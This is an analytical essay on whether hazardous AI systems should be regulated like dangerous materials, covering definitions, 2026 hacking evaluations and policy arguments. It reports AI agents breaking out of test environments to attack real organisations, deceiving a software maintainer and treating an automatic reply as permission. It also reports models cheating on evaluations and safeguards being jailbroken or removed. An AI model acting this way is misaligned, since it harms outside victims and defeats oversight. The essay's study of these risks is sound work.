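# Hazardous Intelligent Software: Whether Some AI Systems Should Be Regulated Like Dangerous Materials

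## What the term means and where it came from

Hazardous intelligent software means computer programs whose intelligence makes them dangerous. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed the term in 2012 for malicious software, such as a computer virus, with real intelligence added. In a broader sense, it covers any artificial intelligence (AI) system able to cause severe harm, whatever its makers intended. The broader sense goes with the idea that some AI systems are dangerous enough for the state to control their development, as it controls work with pathogens and nuclear material. How much sense that idea makes depends on what "hazardous" means, because programs can be dangerous in different ways, not all of which resemble the dangers of pathogens or uranium.

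### From faulty software to intelligent malware

Yampolskiy came to the term by starting with programs that nobody thinks of as weapons. Software runs Wall Street trading, nuclear power plants, social security payments, credit histories and traffic lights, and he thinks each of these is one serious design flaw away from disaster. The possible harm varies widely, since an error in a credit history hurts one household and an error in a reactor's controls could hurt a region. But his underlying point, that ordinary software can do harm without anyone intending it, is fair.

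Other software is designed to do harm. Viruses, spyware, worms (which copy themselves from machine to machine) and Trojan horses (which pose as something useful) are usually called malware, though Yampolskiy calls them "hazardous software". Malware can do damage directly or sabotage the legitimate programs that run critical systems. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, shows how much malware could do without much intelligence. According to International Business Times' *The Machines Are About To Become Self-Aware*, it ran with complete autonomy once its makers had released it, and it reached Iranian uranium enrichment plants that had no internet connection.

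Yampolskiy (2012) took the step to "hazardous intelligent software" in *Leakproofing the Singularity*, where he asked what would follow if malware ever had the abilities of a truly intelligent system. He ended the passage by claiming that such software "would pose risks currently unseen in malware with subhuman intelligence", and he reprinted it in full in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015).

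The original definition is narrow. A program must be malicious and roughly as intelligent as a human. Stuxnet meets the first condition but not the second. The same is true of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and holds them for payment; Yampolskiy told International Business Times that this takes "fairly low-level intelligence". A chatbot that helps both a chemist and a poisoner fails the first condition, because nobody built it to poison people. The closest match on the market today may be the ready-made AI attack tools sold on underground marketplaces, which AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) mentions. These tools lower the skill an attacker needs, but they are not viruses with the intelligence of a skilled attacker.

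### Bostrom's "artificial intelligence hazard"

A year earlier, in *Information Hazards* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had catalogued the ways in which true information can cause harm. In a section on computer systems, he defined an "artificial intelligence hazard" as a computer-related risk that comes mainly from how clever the program is, and not from whatever machinery it "initially" controls.

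Bostrom contrasted an artificial intelligence hazard with a "robot hazard", where the danger lies mainly in physical equipment. His example of a robot hazard is an autonomous vehicle that carries explosive missiles and can launch them on its own initiative. Removing the missiles would remove most of the danger. An artificial intelligence hazard could exist without such equipment. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent program that can do nothing at first except exchange text with human gatekeepers. It might hack or talk its way out, and then persuade people to act for it or take over robots. The word "initially" in his definition matters because such a program starts with no dangerous machinery and uses its intelligence to get it later.

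Bostrom also set a high bar, writing that an AI would need to be very advanced before its own ingenuity could make it a significant threat. A crude virus that shuts down a hospital would not qualify. But he did not require malice, so a well-meaning laboratory could produce an artificial intelligence hazard. The two definitions therefore overlap only on extremely clever malware.

Yampolskiy proposed the narrow sense of the term, but the broad sense also goes back to him. The section "Hazardous Intelligent Software" in *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) begins with the 2012 passage, which covers viruses, and follows it with Bostrom's definition. It then defines "unfriendly" AI as a hypothetical system with general, human-like intelligence whose effect on humanity would be negative. The paper adds that such a system need not be hostile, since being neutral to our needs is enough.

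### Hazard and risk

Bostrom used "hazard" to mean a type of risk, a use that is common in everyday speech but confusing in policy discussions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) separates the two words, defining a risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also treats a hazard as something that happens. Its *Name it to tame it* defines an "AI hazard" as an event in which the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful, and an "AI incident" as one in which the harm occurs.

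Yampolskiy's phrase fits neither of these neatly, since he treats the program itself as the hazard. It fits the sense used on warning labels, where a hazard is something able to cause harm, whether or not harm is likely. The OECD illustrates risk with a chemical plant that might explode. The same plant with the same chemicals is equally hazardous anywhere, but it poses a greater risk in a crowded city than in empty country. Locks, inspections and trained staff also reduce the risk without changing the hazard, which is why governments can permit work on very hazardous things.

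### The 2015 table

In a 2015 paper, Yampolskiy used a table to classify how AI systems become hazardous. One side shows whether the system became dangerous before or after deployment (its release into use), and the other shows the cause. Three causes lie outside the system, and they are a person's deliberate act, a person's mistake, and the environment. The fourth, which Yampolskiy labels "independently", lies inside it and occurs when the system modifies itself. He discusses many examples of each combination, and the table below gives one of his for each.

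| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An army builds a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human approval | A hacker reverses one sign in the goal of a cancer-curing system, which then tries to maximise cancer cases |
| By mistake | Designers give a system goals that disregard human safety | A user issues a badly considered command and the system carries it out |
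| Environment | Researchers extract a complete AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the single bit that keeps a system friendly |
| Independently | A system that grows by improving itself develops goals of its own | A system behaves well for years, passes every test, and then takes over |

Yampolskiy's table includes both design errors and alien signals. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), which restates the scheme, notes that he meant to cover every path to a dangerous system, regardless of how likely each path is or how severe the damage would be. The table therefore lists hazards without assessing their risk. Yampolskiy calls the cosmic ray case highly unlikely.

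The boundaries between Yampolskiy's categories are also unclear. He grants that many problems would fit several of them, and that the line between before and after deployment blurs for a system that keeps rewriting itself. When IBM's question-answering computer Watson picked up swearing from bad data, he classed this as "independently", though it could as easily be called a mistake by the engineers who chose the data. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, classifies them similarly, by who or what caused each one (a human, an AI system, or something else), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. It has no separate category for cosmic rays, and it leaves room for harms that arise from the interaction between people and machines, which Yampolskiy's four causes do not capture well.

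His main conclusion is that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type. He argues that a malicious designer can build in any of the other flaws, so the worst deliberate system is at least as bad as the worst accidental one. He adds that critics who dismiss AI dangers as side effects that may never appear in practice can't use that argument against a system designed to be dangerous.

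The argument works for the worst case, but it does not settle where most of the expected harm lies. That depends on how many malicious people have the skill and money to build a powerful system, compared with how many well-meaning people might build a flawed one, and the table provides no information on this. A definition that starts from malice also has the problem of deciding what counts as malevolent. Yampolskiy observes that an AI the Islamic State built to enforce its law would look malevolent in the West, and that a Western AI for enforcing liberal democracy would look malevolent to the Islamic State. He also admits that it is hard to tell a "malevolent AI" from a somewhat more effective military weapon.

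### Hazardous by design, by defect, by capability

"Hazardous" can therefore mean three things. A system is hazardous by design when someone builds or alters it to do harm. It is hazardous by defect when a bug, a badly chosen goal or a hardware fault causes it to do harm that its makers did not intend. It is hazardous by capability when it could do severe harm if someone used it for that purpose, even though its makers meant well and it works as they planned.

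The 2012 definition is about design. Defect is the most familiar of the three and has the longest record. *Fighting malevolent AI* (Yampolskiy, 2016) listed market crashes caused by trading software, accidents with self-driving cars, and chatbots that turned racist. An article from NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the US National Defense University, makes the related point that programs with no hostile intent of their own had considerable effects on economies and defence departments around the world by following simple goals that people had assigned to them.

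Yampolskiy's table has no cell for capability, because capability is a condition behind the worst entries in every row. A hacker who reverses the sign in the cancer system achieves very little unless the system is already brilliant at medicine, in which case he makes something terrible. Yampolskiy comes close to this point in his closing remarks, where he warns that even a properly designed, benign system may present significant risk simply because of its superior intelligence.

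The comparison with dangerous materials applies to this last sense. Enriched uranium is dual-use, meaning useful for both harmless and harmful ends, and states control it because people could use it to cause harm, even when it is neither defective nor intended for harm. The other two senses suggest other remedies. For systems that are hazardous by design, the obvious tool is criminal law. Yampolskiy, who has also proposed that expert boards review AI research, wanted the deliberate creation of malevolent AI to be a crime. For systems that are hazardous by defect, the obvious tools are testing and product safety. Someone who accepts these remedies may still see no reason to control who develops a capable system that works properly.

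### The words that policy uses

The phrase "hazardous intelligent software" is a keyword of the 2012 paper and seems to have been used little outside Yampolskiy's writing. Governments and international bodies use the terms "frontier models", "high-risk AI" and "systemic risk", which depend on a few technical terms.

Bengio and colleagues define a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction, classification or generation. Most models learn from data rather than following rules that programmers wrote by hand. An AI system combines one or more models with other components. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives user interfaces and content filters as examples. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, can run the model on suitable computers without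 the system's content filters.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It appeals to lawmakers because they can set a number above which a rule applies, called a compute threshold. A capability threshold depends instead on what a model can do in tests. Compute is easier to measure but is only an indirect indicator of danger, so the two thresholds can classify the same model differently.

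A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for compute. The boundary moves as technology progresses and as a system's tools, permissions and surroundings change. Because "frontier" describes a model's rank, a model that was at the frontier three years ago has since left it. It can still do everything it could do then, and the arrival of more hazardous models has not made it less hazardous.

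European Union law defines "high-risk AI" largely by how people use a system, such as in hiring or medical care. "Systemic risk" has two meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise when AI changes behaviour, organisations or social structures, rather than directly from AI capabilities. They note that the EU's AI Act uses it in almost the opposite sense, for risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. None of these terms depends on malice, which was Yampolskiy's starting point. The EU's "systemic risk" is the closest to hazard by capability.

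An agent is an AI system that can plan, use tools and act over many steps with little human direction. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents. Agents make Bostrom's distinction between clever programs and dangerous machinery harder to apply. If an agent with access to a company's servers does damage, its reasoning and its permissions both contributed, and removing either would have prevented the harm.

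An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Some open-weight models are also open source, which means that the developer releases other components, such as code and training data, on terms that let others use and change them freely. Openness matters to the comparison with dangerous materials because of what Bostrom's 2011 paper calls a "data hazard", meaning specific data that create risk once they spread. Bostrom's examples were the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The weights of a sufficiently dangerous model would also fit that description, but they would need only a computer to run on, whereas someone with a sequence or a blueprint would still have to build the weapon.

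## Evidence that AI systems can be hazardous

Most of the evidence that AI systems can be hazardous concerns computer break-ins. Researchers can have a model attack an imitation company network and measure how far it gets, whereas testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen takes a laboratory and months of people's time. Break-ins also account for the best-documented real incidents of 2026, while the evidence on biology is thinner and more mixed.

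### Break-ins on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built "The Last Ones", a simulation of a small company's network with weak defences. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, became the first to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

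In May, a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the April version. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", which the April version had failed to complete.

These networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the April version could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access, but could not say how well the model would do against good defences.

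AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. The figures rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI relied on experts' guesses for the length of many tasks. But it also capped how much computing each model could use per task, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

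By December, the complaint about easy targets had weakened somewhat. AISI had spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated research company with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but two OpenAI models did. The table gives AISI's results for all three networks. The Zero Energy counts are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

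| Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (strong defences) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
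| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The price limits how many such attacks one person could afford to run.

AISI listed many caveats. It had disabled OpenAI's safeguards. The simulated machines ran automated protection, but AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and no security staff watched for intruders. The network lacked the cloud services, real users and ageing equipment that most real companies have. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, though they still had no login details.

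Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more moderate results from challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones. The AISI results therefore can't be dismissed as a product of artificial targets, but it would be wrong to conclude that no real system is safe.

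In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so some scores may partly reflect skill at finding shortcuts in the test.

### Do the disabled safeguards matter?

OpenAI responded to the Zero Energy result by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released one has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a good answer to whether the product is safe to sell but a weaker one to whether the model is hazardous, because safeguards lower the risk without changing the hazard. OpenAI had conceded in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra.

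In December 2025, AISI reported that people could get around the protections of every AI system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The protections were improving, though. Between model generations, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours.

Developers of open-weight models have no reliable way to stop users from removing the safety filters. AISI found in 2026 that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking skill in the first half of 2027, and use it without having to bypass OpenAI's safeguards.

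All of these tests bear on hazard by capability. The models did what their testers told them to do, and did it well.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

The evidence that defects can make AI systems hazardous is newer. As recently as December 2025, AISI had seen no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model it tested, according to Computer Weekly. In July 2026, three organisations found that models had attacked real targets during hacking tests.

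In the first case to become public, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models and data, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal hacking evaluations (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It has since found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It eventually searched about 481 million records of model activity and found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, the model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

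The incidents caused limited damage. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its similarly named fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and it used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by luck.

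AISI had its own incident in the last week of July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

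In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. Help Net Security counts this among the incidents that occurred during testing.

### Human error or faulty models?

Human error contributed to several of these incidents. A misconfiguration connected Anthropic's models to the internet, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Given those choices, the software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". AISI also admits that in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means.

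Anthropic at first took a similar view and described its incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real companies by honest mistake. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model's behavior did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blames "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue and kept working on the task even when this could cause harm.

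Some of the model's reasoning was poor. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines the AISI incident, reports that the model treated everything as simulated partly because the system clock showed a date in 2026. The model took this for an invented future date, but it really was 2026.

Human error explains how the models reached real targets, but not why they attacked them. In AISI's exercise, some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. The Hugging Face breach is the hardest to blame on a careless tester, because the agents broke out of the evaluation themselves. Someone could fairly reply that OpenAI should have contained them better, but they would be accepting that the agents are dangerous.

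The protections on released models might well have stopped much of this. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. It also re-created the Mythos 5 scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. The company is cautious about that comparison because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

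The known losses from these incidents are mostly copied data, deleted records and compromised accounts. Ordinary criminals cause such losses all the time, and they are far less serious than the harm an escaped pathogen could do. However, the small losses do not show that the danger was small, because several outcomes depended on luck. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

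### Measuring how often it happens

After these incidents, AISI built a test to estimate how readily models attack outsiders without being told to. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. They counted how often a model tried to attack software projects outside the exercise. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they depend on. Other language models simulated the computers and people involved, so nothing real was at risk.

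GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the result supports hazard by defect. The 29.2% rate does not describe ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke this behaviour and turned off the filters that OpenAI designed to block it. Some runs also ended before the model had finished, so more time might have raised the rate.

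Souly and colleagues clarified the instructions for the ten most provocative scenarios by adding a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks on outside targets fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. On the same ten scenarios with the original instructions, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. The only reply it received was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and it treated this as approval in 44% of runs.

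The researchers name simulation awareness as the main limitation, since a model may act differently once it notices signs of a test. They think this awareness may have caused some of the attacks. If so, the model might behave better with real targets, but the July incidents make that hard to rely on, because Mythos 5 called its environment simulated while attacking real systems.

OpenAI's testing ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra is much less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic office settings. Unlike AISI, OpenAI has a product to sell, but both results could be right because the rate depends so heavily on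 the situation the testers choose. That makes it hard to rank models by how likely they are to misbehave, and harder still to write a rule that depends on the ranking.

### Attacks by people using AI

In the summer's incidents, the people running the models did not want outsiders attacked. Evidence about deliberate attacks by criminals is harder to get because criminals don't publish their methods. In late November 2026, an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, led to several days without some online services. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI had enabled the attack, citing "the speed and nature of the activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026).

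An attack's speed is weak evidence of AI use by itself, since ordinary automated tools are fast too. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding, and the government has not identified the attacker or the AI tools. Payments continued as normal, and the DWP had no evidence of lost customer data. The case may prove important, but so far it provides little evidence about AI.

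The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, IBTimes UK reports. The attacks involve software that connects AI models to conventional hacking tools, so that the models can plan an attack and adapt when a step fails. Some attacks compromised systems or caused downtime. According to the NCSC, the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no capabilities that ordinary criminals lacked.

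These tools come closer than any other real case to hazard by design, and to Yampolskiy's malicious software with real intelligence. People assembled them to attack, but their intelligence comes from a model, which may well be a general-purpose one, and the rest is conventional hacking software. Anyone trying to control the dangerous part would have to decide whether it is the attack kit or the model inside it. The NCSC also forecasts that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028.

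### Biology

In biology, the concern is that a model could give someone with harmful intentions the expertise they lack. Official statements have sounded confident that models have this ability. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

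A randomised trial published in February 2026 gave a less impressive result. Hong and colleagues assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with or without help from AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the other group. The groups were roughly equal in size, so about four people finished with AI and five without, far too few to tell whether AI helped or hindered.

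The researchers also estimated the effect on a typical single task, where more people succeeded, and found that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that AI was useless.

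The trial gives some reason to doubt the danger. Models that could answer hard exam questions did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, perhaps because so much of the work is manual skill. But the trial used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old, and it tested novices rather than trained biologists, who might know better what to ask. No trial seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Between April and December 2026, models in AISI's hacking tests went from partial success to a perfect score on a much harder network, but the same improvement cannot be assumed in biology, where a model can give advice but a person still has to do the work by hand.

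## The argument for regulating development, and the objections to it

Most companies can sell a product without asking the state's permission, and the law deals with any harm afterwards through fines and lawsuits. Supporters of controlling AI development think that this approach will fail for the most hazardous systems. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some software can cause catastrophic harm.
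2. The harm would fall mainly on people outside the company, and it might be irreversible.
3. The threat of lawsuits does not deter a company from running such a risk.
4. Competition punishes companies that are cautious.
5. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has released them.

The conclusion is that control has to begin during development, before release. Some of these premises have much better support than others, and the conclusion also depends on a sixth premise, about harm that happens before release.

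### Review boards for AI research

Yampolskiy and Fox made an early call for this kind of control in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. Joshua Fox was then a research associate at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI.

Yampolskiy and Fox argued that some AI research was dangerous enough to restrict, as societies already restrict other kinds of research. They pointed to laws that limit experiments on people and animals, and to moratoriums on work on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They also noted that geneticists had largely kept to the safety rules they drew up at the Asilomar conference, although a scientist could have gained an edge by breaking them.

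They saw no problem with narrow AI, which does a single job such as sorting mail or checking spelling. They were concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human ability or more. Such a system could solve all kinds of problems and improve itself, so it might outcompete people for the resources they need to survive. They called research on AGI unethical unless careful safety design came first. They also worried that an AI modelled on the human mind might feel pain, which would make many experiments on it wrong because of the harm to the AI itself.

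They proposed review boards like those that approve medical research. AI experts with training in ethics would read each research proposal and decide whether it was narrow or might lead to AGI. They would restrict projects that might, with measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to a complete ban.

Medical review boards are an encouraging precedent in one respect, because they have regulated experiments since the 1970s even though, as Yampolskiy and Fox concede, they have little formal power to enforce their decisions. But those boards oversee universities, whereas companies build today's frontier models. The distinction between narrow and general AI also fits current systems poorly. A language model that can write poems and attack networks would count as potentially general from the start, so review boards for AI would have to restrict most of the industry. An AI that could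 only break into computers would count as narrow, and the boards would allow it even though it could be very hazardous.

### How bad the harm could be, and who would suffer it

The evidence so far only partly supports the first premise. The known losses from the 2026 break-ins were small. AISI's tests make a disastrous attack on hospitals or a power grid easier to imagine, but no AI system has yet caused a disaster on that scale.

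Arbel, Tokson and Lin, three American law professors, write in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that they "do not consider the likelihood of a large-scale AI calamity to be high". They support strict regulation anyway because they think the evidence is good enough to take the danger seriously, even if its probability is low.

The second premise is stronger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) applies the idea of a "public risk" to AI. The legal writer Peter Huber devised the idea with nuclear technology and mass-produced goods in mind. A public risk comes from a central source, spreads widely, and is "largely outside the individual risk bearer's direct understanding and control". A patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack never had the chance to read about the dangers and refuse them, as a volunteer in a medical trial does.

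Whether the harm would be irreversible depends on its type. A company can often restore its systems from backups, but it can't take back data that has been copied, and deaths are permanent. An epidemic is the clearest case of large-scale irreversible harm, but it is also the case with the least evidence about AI.

### Why lawsuits may not deter

The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa complains in Harvard Gazette's *Where better than universities?* (2026) that "a lot of American law is obsessed with ex post enforcement", meaning enforcement after the harm. She wants rules in place before anyone needs them. But lawsuits often deter careless companies, so the third premise needs an explanation of why lawsuits would fail here.

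Suppose a firm with $20 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. A safety measure costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. The table compares what the measure is worth to society and to the firm, assuming that victims always sue and win.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $500 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at a 1% chance | $5 billion | $0.2 billion |
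| Expected yearly loss at a 0.5% chance | $2.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Yearly saving from the measure | $2.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Yearly cost of the measure | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The measure is worth its cost to society but not to the firm, so a firm that cares only about money declines it. The firm can't lose more than it owns, so the victims bear the remaining $480 billion of harm. A larger award would make no difference, because the firm is already bankrupt.

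The result depends on how much the firm has to lose. A firm with $200 billion to lose would save $1 billion a year by buying the measure, just enough to cover its cost, and a richer firm would save more than it spent. The argument is therefore much stronger for a start-up than for the largest technology companies.

But victims do not always win. If they won only half the time, the firm would need $400 billion in assets to break even. There are reasons to expect their odds to be poor. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, writes that plaintiffs have had little success in court against technology companies. AI agents also make it harder to prove who did what. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center points out in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that an agent may spread a task across thousands of subagents, leaving a chain of decisions that no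 human can easily reconstruct.

Lawmakers could make lawsuits work better. Arbel and colleagues note that many scholars favour strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it was not careless. This would help victims win, but it would not give the firm more money to pay them. Compulsory insurance, which nuclear operators already carry, would go further by making the firm pay for the risk every year. But the insurer would have to estimate the probability of the disaster, which nobody knows how to measure, and pay $500 billion if it happened.

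Lawsuits are still useful. Arbel and colleagues see them as an early warning system, because an injured person can draw public attention to a faulty product much faster by suing than by lobbying the government. When the harm is small enough for the firm to pay for in full, the threat of a lawsuit also gives it a good reason to be careful. The third premise holds only for harms that a firm could not pay for, or that victims could not trace to it.

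### Competition

A conscientious firm might buy the safety measure anyway. The fourth premise is that its rivals would then have $1 billion more to spend each year on better models, and might reach customers first. Arbel and colleagues think being first is so valuable that AI companies will rarely find voluntary guidelines worth following.

The claim that competition always keeps companies from slowing down is too pessimistic. According to Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*, Anthropic recently said it was delaying its next model to make it safer and more secure. So a leading company can choose caution in a competitive market, at least for a while and at a time of great public concern. Competition is better understood as a pressure against caution that grows with each rival that declines to slow down.

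Competitive pressure is a problem for the case for self-regulation in City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*. Self-regulation requires AI companies to collaborate, but the essay itself describes them as "wired for competition, not collaboration". It also quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who says companies govern themselves partly to keep the government from stepping in. If he is right, self-regulation works best when the government is visibly ready to regulate.

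### From release to development

The fifth premise is true of open-weight models. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked a model from Meta how to acquire live 1918 influenza virus to release it. The model, which had cost an estimated $5 million to train, refused to answer. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training, and the altered model gave step-by-step advice. Arbel and colleagues point out that the recipe is not the hardest part of making such a weapon. The weights of a leading open model of that period filled about 140 gigabytes, and anyone could download them in little more than an hour on an ordinary connection. A person who runs a model at home leaves no trace for the authorities to follow.

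A company that has not released a model's weights can withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after releasing them in June 2026, because of a US government export control directive (Domino and Weedon, *Who Is AI Risk For?*, 2026). Withdrawing a model stops the harm from growing, but it does not repair harm already done.

The fifth premise therefore justifies a check before a company publishes a model's weights, but not control over development, since a government could let companies build whatever they liked and stop them only at release. Justifying control over development also requires the premise that a system can do serious harm before its release.

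That was mostly speculation until the break-ins of July 2026. The Institute for Law & AI lists Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI among the organisations that announced serious failures to contain agents that summer. A rule that applied only at release would have done nothing about the Hugging Face breach.

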